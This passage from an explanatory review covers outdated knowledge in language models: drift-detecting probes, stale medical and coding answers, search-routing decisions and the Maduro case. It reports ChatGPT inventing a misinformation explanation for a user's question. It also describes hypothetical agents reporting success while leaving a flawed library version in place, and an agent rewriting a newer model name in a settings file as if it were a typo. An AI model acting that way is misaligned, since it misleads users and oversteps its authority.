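| Gemma-2 9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2 2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Even the lowest restricted score is far above the average of any confidence-based detector. The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower range, 0.80 to 0.93. The signal also appears to be separate from the model's uncertainty. When the researchers removed ten directions associated with uncertainty from the hidden states and retrained the probes, the AUROC for drift changed by no more than 0.007.

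The restriction did not entirely remove the influence of the year, because the remaining questions still covered different years. They could run from 2023 to 2026 for Llama-2, but covered fewer years for the three models with June 2024 cutoffs. Those three models lost the most under the restriction, which is consistent with the year explaining part of the results without it. But they also had fewer changed facts to learn from, which could explain some of the loss.

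To show that the probes detect something about each model, Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. Pennsylvania's governor, for instance, changed between the cutoffs of Llama-2 and Mistral. Each model's own probe then scored its hidden state. Llama-2, which has the earlier cutoff, scored higher in 99.8% of its 618 comparisons with Mistral. In all twelve pairs of models, the one with the earlier cutoff scored higher at least 97.5% of the time.

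The wording of the question can't explain this difference, since it was the same for both models. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the test rules out every explanation based on the input, including the question's year. That goes too far, because the time between the cutoff and that year still differs between the models. A question about 2024 is two calendar years past Llama-2's cutoff but only one past Mistral's. A probe that had learned only that facts are more likely to have changed the longer it has been since the cutoff would also give Llama-2 the higher score.

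One pair of models fits that explanation less well. Mistral's cutoff is only three months before Llama-3.1's, so any question is almost equally far from both, yet Mistral had the higher score in 99.2% of 128 comparisons. Another possible reason is that each probe has its own scale, and Mistral's may tend to give higher scores than Llama-3.1's whatever the question. The test used only facts that had changed, so it cannot separate these possibilities. A further test could run the same two models on facts that had not changed, with the same years in the questions. If the earlier model still scored higher nearly every time, the probes would be responding to distance or scale.

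The argument about two histories also limits what a probe can detect. Before a change happens, a model's hidden state cannot contain information about it, so a high AUROC must come from clues available in advance or from training text later than the stated cutoff. Useful clues would include the year, the type of office and an approaching election. Such a forecast is still useful, but a developer could get much of it without a probe by combining the date, the cutoff and a duration model like Zhang and Choi's. Elbadry and colleagues did not compare their probe with a detector of that kind, so it is unclear how much the hidden state adds.

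They also tested whether the models use this information when they answer. They computed the average difference between the hidden states for stale and correct answers about heads of government, then removed that direction while the models were running. This changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and fewer than 10% of the answers from each of three other models. Adding more of the direction made the outdated name less likely in all five models tested, while the current holder's name became more likely or stayed about the same. Similar shifts occurred in most of the models when their original answers had been correct or invented.

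The researchers conclude that the direction tracks competition between possible answers, or how strongly other names were active while the model was choosing one. This competition could still help identify outdated answers. Josh Shapiro was already a candidate for governor before Llama-2's cutoff, so a rival name may be a sign that an office is about to change hands. But a rival can also be a past holder, or a name the model has confused with the right one. The researchers built this direction differently from their probe, so the result may not explain what the probe detects.

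It is unclear whether any of this carries over to frontier models, since the largest model Elbadry and colleagues tested had 9 billion parameters. A larger model probably holds more facts about term limits and election dates, which could make its forecasts better. But developers also train frontier models to hedge about recent events, which could change how the models represent doubt. Running a probe requires access to a model's hidden states, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

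The questions were also easier than many that users ask. All of them named a year, but people usually ask who the governor is without giving one, and it is unclear whether the signal would appear without a year. The questions covered only four types of fact, in which one person or company replaces another. A security flaw that researchers found after the cutoff has no earlier answer for a new one to conflict with, so a probe of this kind may have nothing to detect.

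A developer who wanted to use a probe to trigger a web search would also need to train it on facts that have changed since the model's cutoff, and these take time to accumulate. If the developer released the model two months after its cutoff, there would be few such facts, and the developer would have to train the probe on little data or wait.

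## Recorded failures: outdated advice and outdated actions

A model's mistake is evidence of outdated knowledge only if dated records show that its answer used to be right or that the correcting fact appeared after the model's cutoff. Such a mistake may be a wrong answer on a test, advice that would hurt someone who followed it, or a contribution to an actual injury or loss. The medical and programming studies that meet this standard record wrong answers and outdated code, but they involved no real patients or customers. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, disrupted work in a Michigan hospital, although the published accounts report no injured patient.

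### Medical advice

Medicine is a good field for testing whether models give outdated advice because professional bodies publish dated guidelines and later replace them. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested models on the same 363 multiple-choice questions, generated from recommendations that differed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's Covid-19 treatment guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which had newer training data, scored over 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs fell before June 2023, scored much lower.

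The researchers conclude that the date of the training data, as well as model size, explains the gap. Their comparison cannot fully separate the two, because LLaMA-3.3-70B has over five times as many parameters as LLaMA-2-13B and came out more than a year later. The OpenAI models also improved in many ways between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. Questions about unchanged recommendations would have helped. If the older models had matched the newer ones on those and trailed only on the changed ones, the cutoff would be the likelier cause.

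Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, came closer to that test by comparing each model's accuracy on older and newer medical reversals, in which official advice had changed. For example, beta-blockers were standard after a heart attack even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally, until later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. All twelve models answered nearly every question correctly when the reversal was years older than their training. On reversals from around the time of training or later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and Llama-3.1-8B 64%. The drop was statistically significant for ten of the twelve models.

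The researchers acknowledge that the recent questions may be harder, since the two sets cover different treatments. Their accuracy figures also don't show how many of the wrong answers repeated the old advice, because answers could also be graded as unclear. Newer models have caught up with many of the changes. GPT-5.5 correctly answered between 92% and 100% of the questions it was given without looking anything up. That result is little evidence of how well it would handle advice that changes after its own cutoff.

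Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how often models choose outdated medical recommendations. They searched an archive of medical papers for successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, then used language models to extract the differences and write 721 questions. Each question had five options: the current recommendation, an older one, two plausible recommendations from neither guideline, and "I don't know". The table shows the percentage of responses for five of the fourteen models they tested.

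| Model | Current recommendation | Older recommendation | Either of the other two | "I don't know" or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 8 | 2 | 46 |
| MedGemma-27B | 54 | 16 | 6 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 25 | 14 | 6 |

GPT-5 chose the older recommendation roughly ten times as often as either of the other two wrong ones, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it three to four times as often. If the models had been guessing when they didn't know the current recommendation, they would have chosen all three wrong ones about equally often. Some of the preference for the older recommendation may come from how the questions were written, since an older guideline is likely to resemble the current one more closely than a made-up alternative does. GPT-4o gave the older recommendation less often than GPT-5, but mainly because it declined more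 than a third of the questions.

The cutoff explains only part of these errors. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text because other papers have had less time to cite them. This may also explain why the Covid-19 study found a much sharper difference. Covid-19 guidance was widely discussed within months, so training data that covered the new version probably included a lot of text about it. A new guideline on a rarer condition may take years to be discussed as much.

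A model that picks the older option once may not hold a firm outdated belief. For guidelines with exactly two versions, Guan and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation, repeating the question for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model with a firm outdated belief would accept the old recommendation and reject the new one for every year. GPT-5 never did this, GPT-4.1 did it in 5% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 13%. In 78% of cases, GPT-5's answers changed from year to year with no coherent pattern. Some of its outdated answers may therefore have been unstable guesses, which would be classed as having no belief behind them under the MASK benchmark.

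When a question asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of its level on current guidelines, so they did not consistently favor old advice. A hospital that used such a model to judge whether a doctor's 2016 treatment met the standards of that year could get the wrong answer because the model applied newer advice.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions whose verdicts had changed in a later review by Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical evidence and updates its conclusions. The models were asked whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Between 32% and 41% of the answers matched the outdated verdict.

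Those percentages sound worse than they are, because a model that chose at random among the three possible verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight models agreed slightly better with the old verdicts than with the new ones, but Llama 3.3 clearly did better on the new ones. The models' explanations are stronger evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, with models often citing reviews that were many years old.

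Most of the new verdicts predate 2023, when the models' cutoffs fell, so the models could have learned them. The titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones in the public training data of OLMo 2. A newer cutoff might therefore leave many of these errors in place.

None of these studies records harm to a patient, and their scores count all wrong answers equally, regardless of how much harm each could do. One of the Cochrane questions was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. The 2011 review called for better studies, and the 2019 review found that the drugs may help, though the benefit may be small and bacteria may become resistant. A parent given the 2011 verdict would have lost little. A patient who took an unnecessary beta-blocker for years could suffer side effects, and a patient who took a drug that regulators had since withdrawn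 could suffer much worse.

### The sepsis alert

In April 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that alerted staff to patients who might have sepsis, because it was producing spurious alerts. It was a statistical model, not a language model, from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, recount the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

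They attribute the problem to Covid-19, which changed the mix of patients and therefore the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever in a hospital patient was better evidence of bacterial infection before the pandemic than on a ward full of Covid patients, but the model still treated it the same way. This is a changed regularity, since the pattern was useful when Epic built the model and became unreliable within weeks.

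*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured the increase in a sepsis model's alerts at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Three weeks before the first Covid-19 cases, the model flagged 953 of the hospitals' 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after the first cases, the number of patients had fallen to 6,634, but the model flagged 1,363 a day, or 21%. At Michigan, nurses had complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission.

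Some of the increase occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. If the same 953 patients had triggered alerts among the smaller number remaining, the share would have risen to about 14%. The remaining patients were also sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can disrupt an understaffed hospital. Their figures therefore confirm the increase in alerts that the nurses reported, but do not show how many of the alerts were false.

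The harm documented in the two accounts is extra work for staff during an emergency and the loss of the alert while it was switched off. Nurses noticed the problem because the model interrupted them too often. If the change in patients had instead made it miss cases of sepsis, they would have seen fewer alerts and might have had no reason to complain.

Finlayson and colleagues also list shifts less obvious than a pandemic. Statins, which lower cholesterol, made older models of heart disease risk inaccurate. A model trained on patients who did not take statins would tend to overestimate the risk for those who do. No single patient's result would look strange, so a hospital would have to compare many predictions with later outcomes to notice the error.

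### Overruled cases and changed voting rules

A court can overrule its own earlier decision, much as a medical recommendation can be withdrawn. For four decades, US courts followed the Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron* and generally deferred to a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A company relying on a model trained before then might conclude that a court would probably side with the agency, and abandon a challenge that it could now win. A model trained since then could still give outdated advice, because its training data includes forty years of judgments that apply the old rule.

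Ahmed and colleagues collected 100 legal reversals, including *Chevron*, but compared settled and recent reversals only in medicine. Their comparison does not show how often the twelve models would state overruled law from memory.

A test about overruled cases can measure how well models read an opinion rather than whether their knowledge is outdated. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases. When asked which case each opinion had overruled, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 73% right. The researchers also named the earlier case and asked whether the opinion had overruled it. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 answered no for 55 of the 236 pairs.

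These errors don't count as cases of outdated knowledge, because the text given to the models contained the answer. GPT-5's scores over time also point to misreading. When asked which case an opinion had overruled, it scored 82% for opinions since 1954 and only 35% for those before 1882, which use older legal language. Outdated knowledge would be expected to lower its scores most on recent overrulings. A lawyer who relied on a wrong answer would still cite an overruled precedent, but a newer cutoff would not have prevented the mistake.

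The review *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a pattern that looks more like outdated knowledge. Models did best on cases several years behind the current state of the law, and could fail on very old cases that still applied. This suggests that their knowledge of recent law is weaker. It doesn't show that their wrong answers repeated rules no longer in force, so it is weaker evidence than the medical tests.

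Audits of voting information also need to check the previous rules. If a chatbot gives a registration deadline that is two weeks too late, comparing the answer only with the current rules won't show whether the state used to have that deadline or the model invented it. Errors about events after a model's cutoff are easier to classify. For example, some chatbots denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, because it took place after their cutoffs.

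An outdated registration deadline can do serious harm even when the change is small, because a voter who discovers the mistake on election day cannot go back and register. Voters can avoid this by checking with the election office in time, but a confident answer gives them less reason to check.

### Old knowledge in code

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands, so it can act on an outdated belief before anyone has read its output.

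The simplest case is a withdrawn function. Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, and a library's maintainers sometimes replace one function with another. They usually deprecate the old function first, meaning that it still works but they advise against using it, and they may remove it in a later version. PyTorch, a machine learning library, has had three names for the function that solves least-squares problems. Its maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, and deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021.

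An agent that learned mostly from code written in 2020 may write `torch.lstsq`, which works in PyTorch versions from that time but stops the program with an error in versions that have removed the function. An agent that runs the program will see the error and can fix it within seconds. The damage is greater when the tests don't reach the call, for example because it is in a calculation that runs only at the end of the year. The agent will then report that the work is finished, and the program will fail months later.

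Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often models suggest outdated functions. They collected 145 pairs of old and replacement functions from eight Python libraries, and found 28,125 places in public code that used one or the other. They then gave seven models the code before each call and asked for the next line.

The models used either the old function or its replacement in only 9% to 23% of completions. When they did, they chose the old one 25% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, which is roughly 3% to 8% of all completions. Completions that used neither function may or may not have worked.

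The models' choice depended heavily on the surrounding code. When they used either the old function or its replacement, they chose the old one in 70% to 90% of cases where the original programmer had used it, but in only 9% to 18% where the programmer had used the replacement. Wang and colleagues link this to the variables and function calls before the gap, which differ between older and newer code. An agent working on an old project is therefore likely to add more old code to it.

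Some of the old functions in these results are not mistakes, because some projects depend on an old version of a library that may not include the replacement. The models had only the preceding lines to work from, and those rarely show which version is installed. But the models also used old functions in some programs where the rest of the code was already written for a newer version.

Old functions made up about 50% to 70% of the relevant suggestions for PyTorch, but less than 20% for NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. Wang and colleagues suggest that old functions are harder to avoid when maintainers have only moved them to another part of the library, because the code around the old and new calls looks almost the same.

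The researchers also tested a program that replaced each deprecated function a model wrote, then had the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls for every open model they tried. The method depends on someone keeping an up-to-date list of replacements.

These are old models, and the largest was GPT-3.5. They wrote single lines of code and didn't run anything, while a current coding agent can run a program and read the warnings, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for agents in 2026. The study found outdated suggestions but didn't track whether they reached working software, so it records no damage.

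Running the program is much less useful for finding security flaws. Suppose a developer asks an agent to let visitors upload photos to a website. The agent chooses an image library it knows and writes an exact version number into the project's list of components. Since the agent's cutoff, researchers have discovered that a specially made photo can give an attacker control of the server, and the maintainers have fixed the flaw in a newer version. The installer downloads the old version because the agent specified it. The uploads work and the tests pass, so the agent reports success.

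Nothing in that sequence produces an error, because the library still does its job, and more testing with ordinary photos would not reveal the flaw. The agent could avoid the problem by letting the installer choose the newest version, or by running a scanner that compares the project's components with a current list of known flaws. But someone has to set up the scanner, or the agent has to think of using it.

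An agent can also do damage by "correcting" something newer than its training data. Suppose a company's program uses Claude Opus 5, and an agent running on the older Claude Opus 4.5 edits the settings file. The new name isn't in the older model's training data, so the agent may treat "Opus 5" as a typo and replace it with a model name from that data. The program still runs, but its users now get answers from an older model. If the agent switched security software to an older version in the same way, it could bring back a flaw that the newer version had fixed.

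The unfamiliar name should prompt a search, but the model can instead assume it is someone else's mistake, and an agent with permission to edit the file can act on that assumption. A chatbot that made the same error would have told the developer that Opus 5 doesn't exist, and the developer, who had chosen it, would have known the chatbot was wrong.

### When a person checks and when nobody does

When a model gives outdated advice, the user has a chance to catch the error before acting on it, but how good that chance is depends on what they know. A doctor who has read the latest guideline may recognise an old recommendation, but a patient usually asks because they don't know the answer. A voter would have to look up the current deadline to notice that a chatbot had given an old one, and the chatbot's answer would then have been of little use.

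An agent's action takes effect without a person checking it first, but the result sometimes reveals the mistake sooner than a person would. A call to a function that no longer exists fails the first time it runs. The harm from bad medical advice may not appear for months, and even then the patient may blame the illness. An agent's action is therefore more dangerous than the same advice mainly when it appears to succeed, such as when the agent installs a flawed version of a library.

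It also matters whether someone can undo the result. A developer who finds an outdated function can restore the previous version of the file from the project's change history. Replacing a flawed library is just as easy, but it won't recover data that an attacker has already copied. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, so there is time to correct it.

Agents also make many decisions in a row. If each decision has a probability p of resting on an outdated belief, and the decisions are independent, the probability that at least one of n decisions does so is

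1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1% and n at 50, this comes to about 40%. Both numbers are illustrative, and real decisions are not independent. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that outdated choices cluster in old projects, so some jobs would contain several and many would contain none. But a person who might have questioned one piece of advice is unlikely to check fifty small decisions as carefully.

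Copies of a model also share the same weights, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Doctors trained in different years and hospitals have different mixtures of old and new knowledge, so a colleague may notice what one of them has missed. If a thousand developers use the same model, many of their agents may choose the same flawed version of a library, which gives an attacker who learns of the flaw many targets. A second agent running on the same model is a poor reviewer because it is likely to approve the choice. Agents can also repeat outdated information from notes they stored, even when their weights are up to date.

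Companies can restore some of the protection by requiring a person to approve each action. But a reviewer who sees only a request to install "version 2.3 of the image library" will approve it if they don't know about the flaw. Approval works better when the request includes the results of a current scan, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's memory or their own.

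## How a model decides whether to look something up

A chatbot with web search can replace an outdated answer with a current one, but only if it runs a search, and most systems don't run one for every question. Either the model or a separate program, called a router, judges whether a search would help. If so, the model writes one or more queries, and a search engine returns titles, addresses and extracts from web pages. The model reads these and writes a reply, usually with links. The search doesn't change the model's weights, so the system must decide again whether to search when the next person asks the same question.

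In the search tools that Google and Anthropic sell to developers, the model decides whether to search. Google says Gemini analyses the prompt and determines whether a search could improve the answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists what leads Claude to search, including recent events, current prices, and facts about people, organisations or products that may have changed. Claude answers directly when a request draws on "stable knowledge", such as established facts, mathematics and coding concepts, or asks for analysis of text already in the conversation. Developers can instruct Claude to search more or less readily.

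Some requests involve both stable concepts and details that change. A least-squares fit is a coding concept that won't change, but PyTorch's maintainers have twice renamed the function that computes one. A model that treats the whole request as a coding concept will write the old name without searching.

Google's earlier tool let developers adjust how readily a model searched. It gave each prompt a score from 0 to 1, which was higher when a search was more likely to help, and searched only if the score passed a threshold, 0.3 by default (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2024, *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search*). According to Google, it always searched at a threshold of 0 and never searched at 1. Google used a threshold because searches add cost and delay.

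### When a search is worth its cost

Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and also bills for the text of the results. In the sample response in its documentation, a single search for Claude Shannon's birth date, a fact that doesn't change, brings the input to 6,039 tokens. The user also waits while the search runs. The search fee is trivial for one answer, but a company that ran one search for each of ten million answers a day would pay $100,000 a day.

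A sensible policy weighs this cost against the risk of an outdated answer. The system should search when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the stored answer is out of date, L is the cost of being wrong and c is the cost of searching.

Suppose an outdated answer counts as a loss of 100 and a search as a loss of 2. If the true chance that the answer is out of date is 3%, the expected loss from not searching is 3, so the model should search. If the model estimates the chance at 1%, it calculates an expected loss of 1 and doesn't search. Over 1,000 such questions, it would give about 30 outdated answers, for a total loss of about 3,000, compared with 2,000 if it had searched every time.

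The rule therefore depends on an accurate estimate of p, and here an error of two percentage points reversed the decision. A model's confidence is a poor substitute for that estimate, because models often give outdated answers confidently.

The harm from a wrong answer also has to be estimated, and the company and the user may disagree about it. The company pays for the search, but a voter who misses a registration deadline suffers the harm from the error. A company that counted only its own costs would search too rarely. At one cent per search, ignoring the delay and the extra text, a 1% chance of an outdated answer justifies a search whenever the error would cost more than a dollar. If Google's score were a true probability, its old default threshold of 0.3 would have implied that an error costs only about three times as much as a search. Google didn't describe the score as a probability,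 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers of medical or legal services should have set the threshold much lower.

The rule also assumes that a search always produces the right answer. If a search corrects an outdated answer only two times in three, the gain from searching in the 3% example falls from 3 to 2, which is the break-even point.

A search can also make a good answer worse. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, define the value of using a tool as the model's score with the tool minus its score without it, so the value can be negative. They asked GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chatbot conversations, once without search and once with it. Another language model rated the factual accuracy of each description. With search, 44% of the 350 descriptions that had scored low or middling without it improved,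 while 32% of the 150 that had scored high got worse.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about the attack. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service built on language models, said that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025".

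The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that WIRED's executive editor told him Claude and Google's chatbot had not made the mistake. ChatGPT had also suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media might have confused the user. Its denial was outdated, since Maduro was free and in office at the model's cutoff, but it made up this explanation for the user's confusion.

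WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the problem was inconsistent decisions about when to search. OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT will choose to search based on what the user asks, and the researchers considered its failure to do so on a plain question about current events a product defect.

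The cutoff explains why the stored answer was wrong, but not why ChatGPT gave that answer when it could have searched. Claude and Google's chatbot also ran on models trained before the raid, and they got the answer right. For a product sold with search, the Tow Center's reading is more convincing. Users who follow WIRED's advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past would also have to allow for a decision they can't see, since the companies don't disclose how their routing works.

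The retest on 5 January is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because other things besides the search decision could have changed in two days. There was far more news coverage by then, for example. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after the WIRED test and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem, but he gave no evidence for this. A router that reacts to a surge of news would also explain his correct answer, as would ordinary variation between answers. Showing that ChatGPT's decisions were inconsistent would have required asking the question many times within the same hour.

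Perplexity's error may have had a different cause. Its spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the system used less computing power on the answer. The phrase "as of late 2025" could also mean that Perplexity did search but found only older pages, in which case the fault would lie in the search itself.

WIRED's question named the event, which should have made this an easy case. But without searching, a model often can't tell an event after its cutoff from an invented one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite mistake, accepting false claims, by adding small false details to questions about real news. Chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of these right, and the one that accepted the false details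 most often did so 64% of the time. A chatbot that accepted whatever users told it would have handled the Maduro question well but done badly on these. A model therefore has reason to search before accepting or denying an unfamiliar claim.

### How often models search when they need to

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, later revised with experiments from August 2026) tested models on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. Most asked who currently holds some office, as in "Who is the current CEO of Company X?" The models could search up to twice, but the instructions did not encourage them to. Whenever a model answered without searching, it was wrong. The last two columns of the table show how many of each model's wrong answers came without a search, calculated from Kale's rates, and the accuracy of a simple alternative that always ran a Google search and gave the model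 a summary of the top two results.

| Model | Searched | Correct | Wrong answers given without a search | Correct when a program always searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 36 of 91 | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 26 of 113 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 23 of 82 | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 18 of 97 | 88.1% |

Between a fifth and two-fifths of the errors came from not searching. The rest came after a search, mostly because the model wrote a poor query or relied on outdated or weak sources. The program that always searched did much better, but it also used a different search engine, so better decisions don't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 skipped the search on only 8% of the questions, too few to account for a gap of nearly 20 percentage points.

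These questions also gave the models a strong hint, because words like "current" suggest that the answer may have changed. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from BBC articles published the day the questions were asked. Each question included the date, which was also a strong hint. With search on, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%, while GPT-5 got 85.0%. With search off, scores fell to between 51% and 61%. The models couldn't have learned about these events in training, and guessing among five options would score 20% on average, so the options must have helped a good deal. When the researchers removed the options from a single day's questions, the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13%.

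Wu and colleagues' questions gave fewer hints. They compared seven models on their 500 descriptions under three policies: never search, always search, and let the model choose. They also calculated the best possible score by taking the better result of the first two policies for each question.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
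| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (searched 32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as the hindsight policy, but on questions where searching didn't help overall, so it scored the same as if it had never searched. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was choosing when to search. The hindsight score overstates what a better policy could achieve, because scores vary between runs and always picking the better of two runs raises the average even if search makes no difference. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which the researchers had to run at a setting that makes its answers vary more.

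Asking the models whether they needed help didn't solve the problem, because their answers often didn't match whether they then searched or whether searching would have helped. A small classifier worked better. It was trained on each open model's hidden states to predict which questions the model would answer poorly without searching. On the descriptions, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, the same score as always searching, with 28% fewer searches. The classifier also did better than most models' own choices when they could search on only 40% of the questions. That comparison favors the classifier, because it could rank all 500 questions first, while the models used up their searches on the first questions where they chose to search.

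Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, because the benefit also depends on what the search engine returns. Classifiers built for this did only slightly better than the models' own choices about whether to search.

Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, an informal test from September 2026, shows the same problem in everyday use. It put five questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with search available. All three correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup. Claude, however, missed a change to Google Home and named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest, although Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Gemini named older Claude models when asked for Anthropic's latest flagship. Five questions from one person can't establish a failure rate, and the article doesn't report which answers followed a search. The article's explanation is that a chatbot "doesn't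 know that it doesn't know". That only partly fits the iPhone answer, because the word "newest" in the question hinted that the answer might have changed.

### Deciding when to look again

An agent that has looked something up must decide later in the task whether to look it up again. A share price from ten minutes ago may already be wrong, while a published regulation is probably still the same. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether models take elapsed time into account. The researchers built 1,864 conversations, from stock trading to archive searches, in which an assistant had already used a tool and the user then asked something that the earlier result would answer. Each had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the assistant should use the tool again, and the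 researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the judges clearly agreed.

They scored 18 models by averaging two rates: how often a model used the tool when people would have, and how often it didn't when people wouldn't have. A model that always used the tool would score 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps on the messages, the best model scored just over 55%, as expected, since the three versions then looked identical. With timestamps, no model passed 65%. Most used the tool more often in both kinds of case, though they should have used it less where people wouldn't have used it.

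The models repeated tool calls more often in longer conversations whether or not they could see timestamps, so they seem to have judged the age of earlier results partly by the number of messages. The Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, cited a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Telling models to be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most others. Further training on people's preferences greatly improved how open models with up to 8 billion parameters handled scenarios they hadn't trained on.

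These results cover models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also use human judgment as the standard, and people can be wrong about whether a particular price or booking has changed. Still, the training result suggests that developers can teach a model when to check again.

### The question a model has no reason to ask

A better search policy helps with the questions a model considers, but advice also rests on assumptions that neither the user nor the model thinks to question. Suppose a tenant pastes a rental contract into a chatbot and asks whether anything in it looks unusual. Under Anthropic's guidance, this is analysis of text already in the conversation, which Claude handles without searching. The contract charges a fee for late rent, and the country has banned such fees since the model's cutoff. The model replies that the fee is standard, which was true before the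 ban. A tenant who already suspected the fee could have asked whether it was legal, but tenants who don't know what to suspect need the chatbot more.

Listing its assumptions and checking each one would help the model only if it thought of the right ones, and it has no more reason to list late fees than to search for them. At a cent per search, checking thirty assumptions would cost only 30 cents.

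A developer can partly solve this problem by searching by subject. A service that reviews rental contracts could look up every change to tenancy law since the model's cutoff before reading any contract, and it would find the ban without the model having to search for late fees specifically. It would still miss a relevant change in a subject that neither the developer nor the model connects with renting. If a new privacy law forbids landlords to track tenants through an app that opens the front door, a search of tenancy law may not find it, and the model would then describe the app as a convenience without warning that the tracking is illegal.

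## When retrieved documents or stored notes are old, or contradict the model

After a search, a model has two versions of a fact, one in its weights and one in the text it has just read. Either can be outdated. Researchers call a disagreement between them a knowledge conflict, and the model has to work out which version is newer to settle it. In the earlier example, a town cut its height limit for fences built without permission from 2 metres to 1.5, and a resident asks about a 1.8-metre fence, which needs permission only under the new limit.

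| Limit the model has stored | Limit on the page it found | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m (current) | 1.5 m (current) | Answers that the fence needs permission |
| 2 m (outdated) | 1.5 m (current) | Follows the page |
| 1.5 m (current) | 2 m (outdated) | Keeps its own answer and tells the resident that the page is old |
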